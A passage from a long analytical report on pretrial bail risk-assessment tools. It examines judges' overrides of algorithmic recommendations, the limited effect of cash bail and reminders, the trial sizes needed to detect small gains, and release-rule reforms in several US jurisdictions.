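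Judges may also follow formulas of their own. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The cases were mainly the more serious misdemeanors, and the magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no deposit, and a bond secured by money. The researchers fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's decisions, using facts such as the defendant's age, earlier warrants and pending cases.

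Decision trees no more than five questions deep reproduced between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Those figures are less impressive than they sound because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases, so always predicting refusal would be right that often. The figures also leave out the decisions that no good tree could explain, which were between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. When the researchers read a sample of the excluded files, they found errors in the data, charges from outside the county, and details of the case that the database did not record.

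The magistrates' formulas differed. Two magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. In a test on matched cases, the same magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of requests at random would agree about 71% of the time, so the 55% probably reflects how the researchers selected the cases. The gap between 76% and 55% therefore matters more than either figure.

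In Harris County, most overrides would replace the county's formula with a magistrate's own, which is nearly as crude and has not been tested against outcomes. Supporters of discretion, by contrast, often describe an override as a human judgment that corrects a crude formula.

### Whether overrides beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the study behind the NBER summary mentioned earlier, studied overrides using 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

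To separate a judge's goals from the judge's skill, the researchers compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they calculated what the failure rate would have been had the algorithm released the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who overrides the recommendations only to be more lenient would still release people in the algorithm's order, so the two failure rates would match. A judge with a higher failure rate than the algorithm has ranked defendants less accurately.

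The researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how often jailed defendants would have failed (missed court or been arrested again) if released. They plotted each judge's failure rate against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone, which gave an estimated failure rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They then did the same for defendants below each risk cut-off.

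The people judges released had a failure rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if the court had chosen at random, so the people in jail were on average safer than the people released. The study is the source of two figures in the NBER summary: the judges' failure rate was 2.4 percentage points above the algorithm's, and 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. In the same study, 69% of judges did worse than random selection.

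These numbers depend on the extended trend line. If the researchers had not used the random assignment of judges, the data would have fit any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the most favorable outcomes beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The extension is short because the most lenient judges release more than 95% of defendants.

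The result seems to conflict with the New York analysis by Kolesár and colleagues, which suggested that jailed defendants there were riskier than released ones. The two cities differ in their laws, their judges and the advice those judges received, so both findings may be correct.

Different goals do not seem to explain the errors. The share of judges who did worse was 91% when the researchers weighted each failure by its cost to society, and the results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests.

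The remaining 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts outside the formula. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The better judges also ordered treatment or counseling more often and money bail less often.

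The weaker judges reacted more strongly to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they detained more low-risk people, and their failure rates did not improve. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Experience, party and a law degree made no clear difference to which group a judge was in.

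Judges' performance relative to the algorithm persisted from their early cases to their later ones, which suggests that it reflects skill. When a judge's early cases predicted a failure rate one point above the algorithm's, the failure rate in that judge's later cases averaged 0.69 points above it. A chief judge might therefore want to let the best judges override the algorithm freely and restrict the rest, but the researchers caution that the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rate them reliably.

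In a study for the research institute RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who departed from the advice often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the grade of the charge. The researchers could not explain about half of the variation from what they knew about the judges.

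The judges who followed the advice most often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least often, and the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Suppose the strict judges release 20 of every 100 defendants and the lenient judges release 60. If 15% of the extra 40 people were arrested again, the lenient group would have six more arrests per 100 defendants. A gap that large should be visible in even a moderately sized study. Its absence suggests that the strict judges' extra detentions prevented little crime, or that later crimes by the people they detained made up the difference. The comparison does not show that the tool ranked defendants well, since the judges who followed it were also more lenient.

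### How much of the gain survives the judge

Four of these studies measure how far a recommendation or a score moved decisions in otherwise similar cases.

| Place | What changed | Effect on the judge's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Commissioner saw a new-arrest score of 5 | Signature bonds fell by 13 points |
| Utah | Judge saw a recommendation of recognizance | Recognizance rose by 8 points |
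| Kentucky | State added a recommendation against money bail | Orders without money bail rose by 10 to 15 points |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Recommendation switched from release to detention | Releases fell by nearly 14 points |

The last row is the closest match to a slightly better forecast moving a defendant across the release line, because only the recommendation changes. In the mid-Atlantic city, such a change altered the outcome for roughly one defendant in seven, even though judges there agreed with 82% of all recommendations.

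If judges in the example court of 100,000 cases respond in the same way, c is about 0.14. The one-point gain in precision would then prevent about 35 failures instead of 250, without accounting for bail that fails to work. This estimate assumes that judges respond equally to correct and incorrect changes in the advice. If they mostly accept the correct ones, c is higher, but the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city suggests that few judges can tell which changes are correct.

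### How large a trial would have to be

A trial could check such a small effect only if it were enormous. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each group is:

cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the new forecast. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. In the example court, 12.5% of all defendants fail under the old forecast, counting jailed defendants as not failing. The table shows how quickly the required numbers grow.

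| Fall in failures | Failure rate afterward | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 11.25% | 10,500 |
| 5% | 11.88% | 43,000 |
| 2% | 12.25% | 270,000 |
| 1% | 12.38% | 1.1 million |

To detect the 2% fall that the one-point gain in precision produces, a trial would need about 540,000 cases in total. Dane County enrolled 1,891 in its first year and at that rate would need almost 290 years. With c at 0.14, the trial would need about 14 million cases in each group, or 28 million in total, which is nearly four times the number of arrests in the country in 2024. A trial the size of Dane County's or Utah's that finds no significant effect therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a one-point gain is real.

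A court could learn more from fewer cases by randomizing only the defendants for whom the old and new forecasts lead to different recommendations. In the example, 2,500 of the 100,000 defendants switch between jail and release. Of these, 500 fail under the old forecast and 250 under the new one, so the group's failure rate falls from 20% to 10%. If judges followed the forecasts exactly, about 200 defendants per group would be enough to detect the difference, and the court would need to screen roughly 16,000 cases to find them. If only 14% of the changed recommendations altered the judge's decision, the trial would need about 12,500 defendants per group, drawn from about a million cases.

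## Whether bail conditions prevent the predicted failures

Even if a forecast is right and the judge acts on it, the defendant may still miss court or commit a crime. A risk score estimates how likely a person is to fail if the court releases him without conditions, not whether a deposit, a weekly check-in or an ankle monitor would change that likelihood. In the earlier formula, e is the share of predicted failures that the court's order prevents, and this effect can differ widely between two people with the same score.

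### Four groups of defendants

In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues group defendants by what each would do under two possible orders, recognizance and cash bail. If failure means a new arrest, there are four groups, one of which they call "hopeless".

| Group | On recognizance | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No arrest | No arrest |
| Preventable | Arrest | No arrest |
| Backlash | No arrest | Arrest |
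| Fails either way | Arrest | Arrest |

Cash bail helps only with defendants who would fail if released on recognizance but not if released on bail. It burdens defendants who would succeed either way without preventing any failures, and it causes some others to fail, perhaps because they lose a job during the week it takes their family to collect the money. A risk score cannot separate the defendants bail helps from those who fail either way, because police would arrest both after release on recognizance.

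Suppose Ana and Ben each have a 40% chance of a new arrest on recognizance, so their scores are identical. The chances that they belong to each group are very different. (These figures are invented.)

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 58% | 50% |
| Preventable | 30% | 5% |
| Backlash | 2% | 10% |
| Fails either way | 10% | 35% |
| Risk on recognizance | 40% | 40% |
| Risk with cash bail | 12% | 45% |

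Suppose a new arrest costs society $50,000, and imposing cash bail costs $10,000 in jail spending and hardship. Releasing Ana on recognizance costs $20,000 on average. Cash bail costs $10,000 plus 12% of $50,000, or $16,000, so the court should impose it. For Ben, recognizance also costs $20,000, but cash bail costs $32,500, so the court should release him on recognizance.

A court that relied on the risk score alone would treat the two defendants the same way. In the framework of *Triage Score*, acting on a risk score amounts to assuming that a crime committed under cash bail costs nothing. Bail would then cost $10,000 for either defendant and look better than recognizance for both.

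The calculation uses only the last two rows of the table, so a court could do it with two forecasts per defendant, one for each order. A triage score, as the paper defines it, estimates the chance that a defendant belongs to each group. Imai and colleagues set out the method but do not build such a score for any court. Nobody could check the score for individual defendants, because each defendant gets one order and the records show only the outcome under that order.

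### How the verdict on the PSA depends on costs

Imai and colleagues used this framework to reexamine the Utah trial, which randomized whether the judge saw the PSA. They set the loss from a crime by someone on recognizance at 1 and varied three other values: the loss from cash bail itself, the loss from a crime by someone under cash bail, and a "regret" penalty for choosing one order when the other would have ended without an arrest. For each combination, they tested whether judges did better with the PSA, better without it, or about equally well as far as the data could show.

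The larger the loss assigned to cash bail, the wider the range of values for which judges did better with the PSA. Utah judges imposed cash bail often, and the PSA moved them toward recognizance, so anyone who assigns a large loss to bail will tend to favor the PSA there. A small regret penalty also widened the range. A large one had a weaker effect, because the penalty also applies to releasing someone whom bail would have stopped. Increasing the loss assigned to crimes committed under bail generally favored the PSA too, but it had the opposite effect for violent arrests when there was no regret penalty.

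The trial therefore cannot show whether the PSA improved decisions until someone chooses how much weight to give each harm. The answer also depends on how local judges tend to decide. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that in Dane County, the PSA's recommendations tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions when the two disagreed. Giving heavy weight to the harm of cash bail would therefore count against following the PSA there, although it counts in the PSA's favor in Utah.

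This comparison of judges with and without the PSA is reliable. When judges choose between only two orders, it relies on the random assignment and requires no assumption about why a judge ruled as he did. The same paper also estimates the best possible rule for assigning cash bail, which requires the stronger assumption that the researchers' records include everything that affected both the judge's order and the defendant's later behavior. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than elsewhere because judges there ruled from a file. Imai and colleagues had the same files and used a language model to turn the officers' written accounts into numbers that their analysis could adjust for.

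### The 5% estimate from Dane County

Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail changes the behavior of about 5% of the people arrested in Dane County. Someone in this group would, for example, miss court or commit a new crime on a signature bond but not under low cash bail. If that is right, even an excellent risk score could not have done much, because the decision it informed rarely affected what people did.

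When commissioners saw the PSA, 13 fewer in every 100 defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 received a signature bond. If bail deterred 5% of those 13 from failing, the stricter orders prevented about 0.65 failures per 100 defendants, far too few for the trial to detect.

The estimate also gives a rough value for e. About 29% of defendants in the first year's data missed court. If 30% would miss court on a signature bond, and bail would change the behavior of 5% of all defendants, then bail prevents 5 of every 30 failures, or one-sixth.

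Griffin and colleagues offer bail's weak effect as one of two possible explanations for the trial's null result. They call both their "current best guesses" and are checking whether the same pattern appears in other places where they run trials.

The raw figures from the trial's first year are consistent with small cash bail having a weak effect. In the cases that Imai and colleagues analyzed, 31% of defendants with signature bonds missed court, compared with 33% of those with cash bail of up to $1,000 and 15% of those with higher bail. These rates do not measure bail's effect, because commissioners set bail more often for people with higher risk scores, and higher bail may reduce missed court dates mainly by keeping people in jail.

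The 5% estimate also excludes a backlash group, because it treats everyone else as unaffected by bail. Evidence from Pennsylvania suggests that the group exists. Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman (2016), in *The Heavy Costs of High Bail*, compared defendants in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh who were assigned by chance to judges with different bail habits. They estimate that money bail raised the likelihood of conviction by 12% and recidivism by 6–9%. If recidivism rose on average, money bail must have led more people to reoffend than it kept from reoffending.

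### Cash bail as a forecast of who can pay

A judge who sets cash bail has to predict how much money the defendant can raise, as well as the risk of releasing him. A judge might set a $500 deposit for a low-risk man, expecting him to pay it and go home, but if the man has only $80, he stays in jail. Another judge might set $10,000 to keep a man he considers dangerous in jail, but if the man's brother has the money, he is out by evening. A better risk score would correct neither mistake, because it contains no information about savings or relatives.

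These mistakes can cancel most of the benefit of ranking people by risk. Suppose a court sets cash bail for 100 people, 50 with a 10% risk and 50 with a 40% risk, and half of each group can pay. The court then jails the 25 low-risk and 25 high-risk people who can't. If jail prevents every failure and bail has no effect on those who pay, this prevents an average of 12.5 failures, the same as jailing 50 people at random. Jailing the 50 high-risk people would prevent 20.

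*Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (Ouss and Stevenson, 2022) cites the best available national figures, which cover felony defendants in large urban counties in 2009. Cash bail kept 33.7% of them in jail, and 38.2% paid it and left, so a little over half of those with cash bail went home. If paying did not change how people behaved afterward, and those who paid were as risky as those who could not, cash bail in those counties prevented at most about 47% of the failures judges feared.

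### What happened when Philadelphia dropped small bails

Supporters of cash bail reply that paying does affect behavior, because a defendant who misses court loses the money. Ouss and Stevenson tested that claim using a policy change in Philadelphia. On February 21, 2018, the newly elected district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that his office would stop requesting money bail for 25 offenses, which accounted for about two-thirds of the cases filed in the city. The magistrates who set bail do not work for the district attorney and could still impose it. Ouss and Stevenson compared 22,589 eligible and ineligible cases from before and after the announcement.

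Releases on recognizance rose by 11 percentage points among eligible defendants, from about 50%, but the share who spent at least three nights in jail did not change detectably. Most people who newly received recognizance would have been released anyway, after paying a deposit of $500 or less, agreeing to supervision, or accepting an unsecured bail that they would owe only if they missed court. This disappointed reformers who wanted to shrink the jail population, but it allowed a clean test of release conditions, because the reform changed them while leaving the number of people released about the same.

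Missed court dates and new charges did not rise detectably. The study rules out an increase in missed court dates of more than 0.9 points among all eligible defendants, but only about 11 in 100 of them received a different order. The limit is therefore looser for those switched to recognizance, at 8.8 points, or 3.8 points in a version that uses differences between magistrates. It is one or two points for offenses where the reform mainly removed cash bail and left supervision unchanged.

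About 25% of eligible defendants missed court before the reform. If those who lost their cash bail missed court at a similar rate, a limit of two percentage points means that small bails prevented at most about 7% of the absences that would have occurred without them. That is lower than the rough estimate of one-sixth from Dane County.

Ouss and Stevenson also looked for signs that the magistrates had already released without conditions everyone who didn't need them. The strictest magistrate increased release on recognizance by 30 percentage points, and the two who had been most lenient increased it by 6 to 11, in each case without a detectable rise in failures. Results for individual magistrates are imprecise, but they don't suggest that the city had run out of people on whom bail had no effect.

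They suggest several reasons why the money made so little difference. A missed hearing already brings an arrest warrant and possible punishment, so the risk of losing a deposit may add little incentive to appear. Some people come to court because a judge told them to. Others miss court because of addiction, mental illness or a chaotic life, and a financial penalty does not help someone who has lost track of the date.

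The result applies to small bails for less serious charges and provides little evidence about large bails, which work mostly by keeping people in jail. Philadelphia also has few commercial bondsmen, who elsewhere remind clients of court dates. Ouss and Stevenson cite a 2004 study by Helland and Tabarrok in which felony defendants released through a bondsman missed fewer court dates than similar defendants on recognizance. That study matched defendants on their recorded characteristics, so bondsmen's choice of clients could account for some of the difference. A county where bondsmen do much of the reminding would need to replace that service before dropping cash bail.

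### Reminders and clearer summonses

If people miss court because they forget, the remedy is to remind them. In a 2020 study by Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, as reported by Ouss and Stevenson, making the court date easier to notice on a citation reduced missed court dates by 13%, and text-message reminders reduced them by 21%.

In the example court of 100,000 cases, 12,500 of the 75,000 people released fail. If all those failures were missed court dates, and text reminders worked as well there, reminders would prevent about 2,600 of them. The one-point gain in precision would prevent at most 250. This comparison favors reminders, because people who receive a citation may differ from those who go before a judge, and a text message does not prevent new arrests. Even if reminders worked only a quarter as well, they would prevent more than twice as many missed dates as the better forecast.

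Courts can also text reminders to all defendants without ranking them by risk. If a text costs $1 and a missed hearing costs $1,000, a reminder is worth sending to anyone with more than about a 0.5% chance of missing court, which is nearly everyone.

A court that does so will gain less from a better ranking. In the earlier example, swapping a person with a 40% risk for one with a 20% risk prevented 0.2 failures on average. If reminders cut both risks by 21%, each swap prevents about 0.16, and the 250 prevented failures fall to roughly 200. A county that buys a better model first may credit it with preventing some failures that a text message would have prevented for a few cents.

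### Supervision and electronic monitoring

The evidence on supervision is weaker. For the Philadelphia offenses where the reform mainly removed supervision, Ouss and Stevenson found little change in defendants' behavior, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The earlier examples assumed that supervision prevents a fifth of all failures or a tenth of violent arrests, and the data cannot confirm or rule out effects of that size.

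The measured failure rate of pretrial supervision can depend heavily on whether failure means a new charge or a new arrest. In June 2026, San Francisco was deciding whether to replace a nonprofit that supervises defendants, at $8 million a year, with a division of the probation department that would cost $12.7 million. *New data complicates decision to replace SF pretrial services* (Neely, 2026) reports that the sheriff's department credited the nonprofit with a 94% success rate because only 6% of its clients were charged with a new offense in 2025. The court's preliminary data show that about 30% of the same clients were arrested again. The two rates can differ because police can arrest people whom prosecutors never charge.

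The court said that the 70% was similar to what a state pilot of probation supervision had reported five years earlier. But the two programs ran at different times and in different places, and they used different kinds of supervision. Neither figure shows what these clients would have done without supervision, which a county needs to know before it orders supervision for people just above a risk cutoff.

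Electronic monitoring raises the same problem, because its value depends on what it replaces. A monitor that lets someone leave jail may be worthwhile even if it prevents fewer failures than detention would. For someone whom the judge would otherwise have released on recognizance, the same monitor adds a burden that only the failures it prevents can justify. It can also send a safe person to jail if a dead battery counts as a violation. ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), by a behavioral-design organization that worked on New York City's release assessment, warns that overuse of such conditions leads to "net-widening", an unnecessary expansion of social control, but does not estimate how often that happens. A county that plans to monitor the people whom a new forecast flags should first find out how many of them its judges now release without a monitor.

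### When a correct forecast does harm

A county that improves its risk score can rarely afford a new trial of the new version. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose using an old trial to work out a range for the new model's effect. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that decision-makers put more trust in a more accurate model, which helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong.

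Zhang and colleagues' first assumption, that people do no worse when the judge sees a correct prediction, may not hold for bail. Suppose an old model underestimated Ben's risk and the judge released him. A new model correctly puts his risk at 40%, so the judge sets cash bail, which raises it to 45%. The more accurate prediction has led to a worse outcome. Zhang and colleagues propose testing the assumption with data from an earlier trial that compared two models, by looking at the people about whom the models disagreed. If those people did worse when the judge saw the correct prediction, the assumption is false. If they did not, it could still be false.

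The method works best when researchers eventually learn the true outcome for everyone in the trial, as doctors often do with a diagnosis. Courts do not learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. The method can be extended to some kinds of missing outcomes, but a court would have to justify further assumptions about these defendants.

### The example with both discounts

The one-point gain in precision was worth 250 fewer failures per 100,000 cases, on the assumption that judges followed the ranking and detention prevented every failure. Now suppose that judges act on half of the changed rankings, and that the condition they impose prevents a fifth of the predicted failures:

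250 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 25

Both shares are illustrative, and no study measured them together. The one-half share is generous, since one in seven defendants in the mid-Atlantic city got a different outcome when the recommendation changed. The one-fifth share is close to the rough one-sixth from Dane County. The table shows how much the result depends on these shares.

| Share of changed rankings that judges act on | Share of predicted failures that the condition prevents | Fewer failures per 100,000 cases |
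|---|---|---|
| All | All | 250 |
| Half | All | 125 |
| Half | One-fifth | 25 |
| One-seventh | One-sixth | about 6 |

The 25 additional failures that the better forecast prevents are also a smaller share of a larger total. The court imposes the condition on 25,000 people, of whom 7,500 would fail if released on recognizance. If the condition prevents a fifth of those failures, 18,500 failures still occur in the county. The better forecast lowers that to 18,475, a drop of about 0.14%.

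Improving the condition would prevent far more failures than improving the forecast. With the old forecast, a condition that prevented 21% of the predicted failures instead of 20% would prevent 75 more, three times the gain from the better forecast. A condition that prevented 40% would prevent 1,500 more.

The court could also use the better forecast to impose fewer conditions. If judges act on half of the changed rankings, the court could lift the condition from about 500 people without any rise in failures. As before, that number does not depend on how well the condition works, so a court with ineffective conditions gains more from the forecast by releasing people on recognizance than by trying to prevent more failures.

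## Better forecasts compared with more lenient release rules

A county that wants to do less harm can improve the ranking of defendants or change the rule that decides how many of them are released. A legislature can change the rule in one vote, for example by requiring release without cash for most misdemeanors. Rankings improve slowly, and in the New York simulation a modern machine-learning model beat an older one by about two points of precision. But under a more lenient rule, some of the additional people released will miss court or be arrested.

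### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, worked out a general version of this choice. Imagine a school district that can tutor only some of its students. Each student would gain a different amount, so the district predicts the gains from school records and tutors the students with the largest predictions. It can do more good by predicting better or by paying for more places. Perdomo's ratio compares the two:

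prediction-access ratio = benefit of slightly more access / benefit of slightly better prediction

If the ratio is 5, a small increase in access does five times as much good as an equal increase in accuracy. The district should then add places unless the increase in access costs more than five times as much as the increase in accuracy.

In Perdomo's simplest model, the gains follow a bell curve and the ratio is roughly γs / α, where α is the share of students the budget covers and γs² is the share of the variation in gains that the predictions explain. If the predictions explain 1% of the variation and the budget covers 1% of students, γs is 0.1, α is 0.01, and the ratio is about 10.

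A second model covers yes-or-no gains, such as whether tutoring leads a student to graduate. A hidden score determines the gain, and the ratio is roughly γt / α^(1/γt²), where γt² is the share of the variation in that score that the predictions don't explain. With the same 1% figures, γt² is 0.99 and the ratio is about 104. When places are scarce and tutoring mostly helps, tutoring two students is better than working hard to find the one who would benefit most.

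*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applies the ratio to agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. The table lists the paper's symbols and the closest equivalent of each in the example court of 100,000 cases.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example court |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of people the agency can screen | 25% detained |
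| β | Share of people who count as worst-off | 20% would fail |
| R² | Share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain | about 0.07 |
| V | Share of the worst-off whom the screening reaches | 37.5% (recall) |

(The R² here assumes that each defendant has an underlying tendency to fail that follows a bell curve. It is not comparable with the earlier R² figures.)

The ratio is now the rise in V from a small increase in α, divided by the rise in V from an equal increase in R². Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues proved that it is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and α is no larger than β. Better prediction matters most when the predictions explain almost none of the variation in outcomes, or when they are nearly perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as are in need.

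They tested the theory on 553,980 spells of unemployment in Germany, about 15% of which lasted more than a year. Their model had an R² of 0.15. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells reached 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25% reached 56%. For most screening capacities, adding capacity did more than improving the model. A decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper reached only 1–8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the full model.

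### Why the ratio fits bail poorly

Applying the ratio mechanically to the example court leads to the alarming conclusion that it should jail more people. Detaining one more defendant in every 100 would catch about 250 more of the people who would fail, because about 25% of defendants near the release line would do so. Raising R² by one point would catch about 200 more, so the ratio is 1.25.

The advice is wrong because V counts each failure caught but subtracts nothing for the 750 people the court would jail needlessly. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm, which is reasonable when it means an unneeded meeting with a job counselor. Perdomo also limits the results to social goods, and points out that when an intervention can hurt people, predictions have a second use in identifying those it would hurt. Better prediction is therefore worth more in bail decisions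 than the formulas imply.

A court could instead treat release as the good it allocates. Most defendants would benefit, as the theory requires, but the theory's strongest results concern scarce goods, and release is not scarce in the example court, which already releases 75% of defendants. Releasing more people also saves a county money on jail, whereas providing more tutoring costs a school district money.

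The comparison still works if the court counts both harms in dollars. The table uses the earlier figure of $15,000 per detention and assumes that detention prevents every failure. It compares releasing 1,000 more people with a one-point gain in precision, which prevents 250 failures.

| Cost of one failure | Release 1,000 more, if 25% fail | Release 1,000 more, if 50% fail | One more point of precision |
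|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2.5 million | –$10 million | $12.5 million |
| $30,000 | $7.5 million | $0 | $7.5 million |
| $10,000 | $12.5 million | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| $1,000 | $14.75 million | $14.5 million | $0.25 million |

If the typical failure is a missed hearing that costs $1,000, changing the rule is worth more than 50 times as much as improving the forecast, but improving the forecast is worth more if the typical failure is a crime that costs $50,000. The last column also assumes that judges follow the ranking. If they act on only one in seven changed recommendations, as in the mid-Atlantic city, the top figure in that column drops to about $1.8 million, which is less than the gain from release at a 25% failure rate.

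The table includes a 50% column because the additional people released under a more lenient rule may be riskier than the example assumes. Kolesár and colleagues found that if New York City's most lenient tenth of judges took over every case, a little over half of the additional people released would miss court or be arrested. Separate estimates for Black and white defendants were similar. Because a missed hearing and a violent felony both count as one failure, the average harm per failure may be low even though the failure rate is high.

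### How a presumption of release limits forecast errors

A presumption of release makes release the default for certain charges. The strongest version sends people home without a hearing, so a wrong forecast cannot keep them in jail. A weaker version lets the judge depart from the presumption, and a wrong forecast can still lead the judge to do so.

Suppose 60,000 of the example court's defendants face low-level charges and 40,000 face serious ones. The court detains 15% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 25,000 people in total. Its precision is 30% in both groups.

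| | Low-level charges | Serious charges |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Detained | 9,000 | 16,000 |
| Would have failed | 2,700 | 4,800 |
| Needlessly detained | 6,300 | 11,200 |

Automatic release for low-level charges would prevent 6,300 needless detentions but lead to 2,700 more failures. At $15,000 per detention, the rule's benefits exceed its costs as long as the additional failures cost less than $35,000 each on average, which is likely if most of them are missed hearings and petty offenses.

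A better forecast could not realistically spare as many people from needless detention. To cut needless detentions by 6,300 while still detaining 25,000 people, the court would need a precision of about 55%. The most accurate tools in the review cited earlier correspond to a precision of just under 40%. The presumption also makes later improvements less valuable, because with only 16,000 people detained, an extra percentage point of precision prevents 160 failures instead of 250.

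The court would still make the same errors on serious charges, detaining 11,200 people who would not have failed, and their cases may last longer. The charge also becomes a crude forecast. The 21-year-old accused of car theft goes home without a hearing if the prosecutor charges him with a misdemeanor, but a judge may jail him if the charge is a felony. This gives the prosecutor much of the power that the judge used to have.

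A risk score can also help release more defendants without deciding who stays in jail. *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, recommends letting designated officials release eligible defendants before the first appearance, with help from a risk score. The score would never be the sole basis for detention, and a defendant it wrongly rated as high-risk would wait for a hearing.

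### Places that combined new rules with risk scores

Most places that changed their release rules changed several things at once. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn that it is hard to separate the effect of a risk score on jail populations from the effect of wider reforms, such as changes in how prosecutors work.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, switched from another risk score to the PSA in 2014 and changed its release policies at the same time. *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, a study by the nonprofit research organization MDRC, compares the results with an estimate of what would have happened without the reforms. It found that judges relied less on money bail, fewer defendants stayed in jail, and fewer pleaded guilty. It found no evidence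 of a change in the share of defendants who made all their court dates or who faced new charges, even though more defendants than before were accused of felonies.

Most of the change in release conditions came before staff had completed the PSA report, so the report could have had at most a small effect on judges' orders. Mecklenburg is good evidence that a county can release more people without more failures, but it only weakly supports the claim that a score makes this possible.

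Kentucky's 2011 law, described earlier, changed the default and the recommendations but not the forecast, and releases rose only slightly. Stevenson's study also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose after the law, though other changes in those years could explain part of this.

New Jersey sharply reduced its use of cash bail in 2017 and gave judges the PSA. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention since then. They overstate the score's role by describing the reform as replacing judges' discretion with an algorithm, since judges still make the decisions. The fall in detention also cannot show whether the people released came back to court, or how much detention would have fallen under the new rules without the score.

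### Places that relied on the charge

Harris County, Texas, adopted a more lenient release rule that does not rely on a forecast. A 2016 class action challenged the county's misdemeanor bail system, and a federal court found that the system worsened poverty without "meaningfully" promoting public safety or court attendance. Under the 2019 settlement, most people arrested for misdemeanors go home promptly without a hearing. People accused of family violence or repeat drunk driving, and people who have violated an earlier bond or have an outstanding warrant, first see a judge at a hearing where they have a lawyer.

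*Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*, a report from Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice, finds that public safety improved during the settlement's first six years. The settlement may not have caused the improvement, since crime and policing changed in many places over those years, but the finding is evidence against the fear that automatic release would lead to a large rise in crime.

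The settlement's more lenient rule for one group of defendants did not make Harris County magistrates lenient toward the rest. In the study described earlier, magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases that still went to them.

Connecticut's experience was more disappointing for reformers. A 2017 law ended cash bail for misdemeanors, except in domestic violence cases and for defendants whom a judge considers a serious flight risk, a danger to the public or likely to obstruct the case. *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same* (Whiting, 2026) reports figures from the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy group that works to reduce incarceration. The state held just under 4,000 people before trial in an average month of 2016, 3,600 in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026, a decline of about 12% over the decade. From 2019 to 2025, the number held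 before trial fell 16% in Massachusetts, and Pennsylvania's whole jail population fell 25%.

The law appears to have left out most of the people in Connecticut's jails. Class D felonies, the state's lower-level felonies, made up 21% of the pretrial population in 2024 and 2025. The median bail was $50,000, compared with $5,000 in the other places Vera studied, and the median stay was 42 days. The average number of people booked for failure to appear rose from 180 a day in 2019 to 311 a day in 2026, and more than half of such charges in 2024–2025 were misdemeanors. The evidence is a comparison of counts over time and does not involve a risk score. It includes no group of similar defendants whom the law did not affect, so the jail population might have been higher without the law.

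Two smaller changes had better results. During the pandemic, Palm Beach County, Florida, lowered the bond amounts for some felonies. Pretrial Justice Institute (2025) summarizes research that linked the lower amounts to more releases and shorter stays, with no increase in missed court dates or new arrests. After Virginia lawmakers removed legal presumptions against bail, the state's sentencing commission found more releases and minimal effects on missed court dates, according to Shang (2024), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*.

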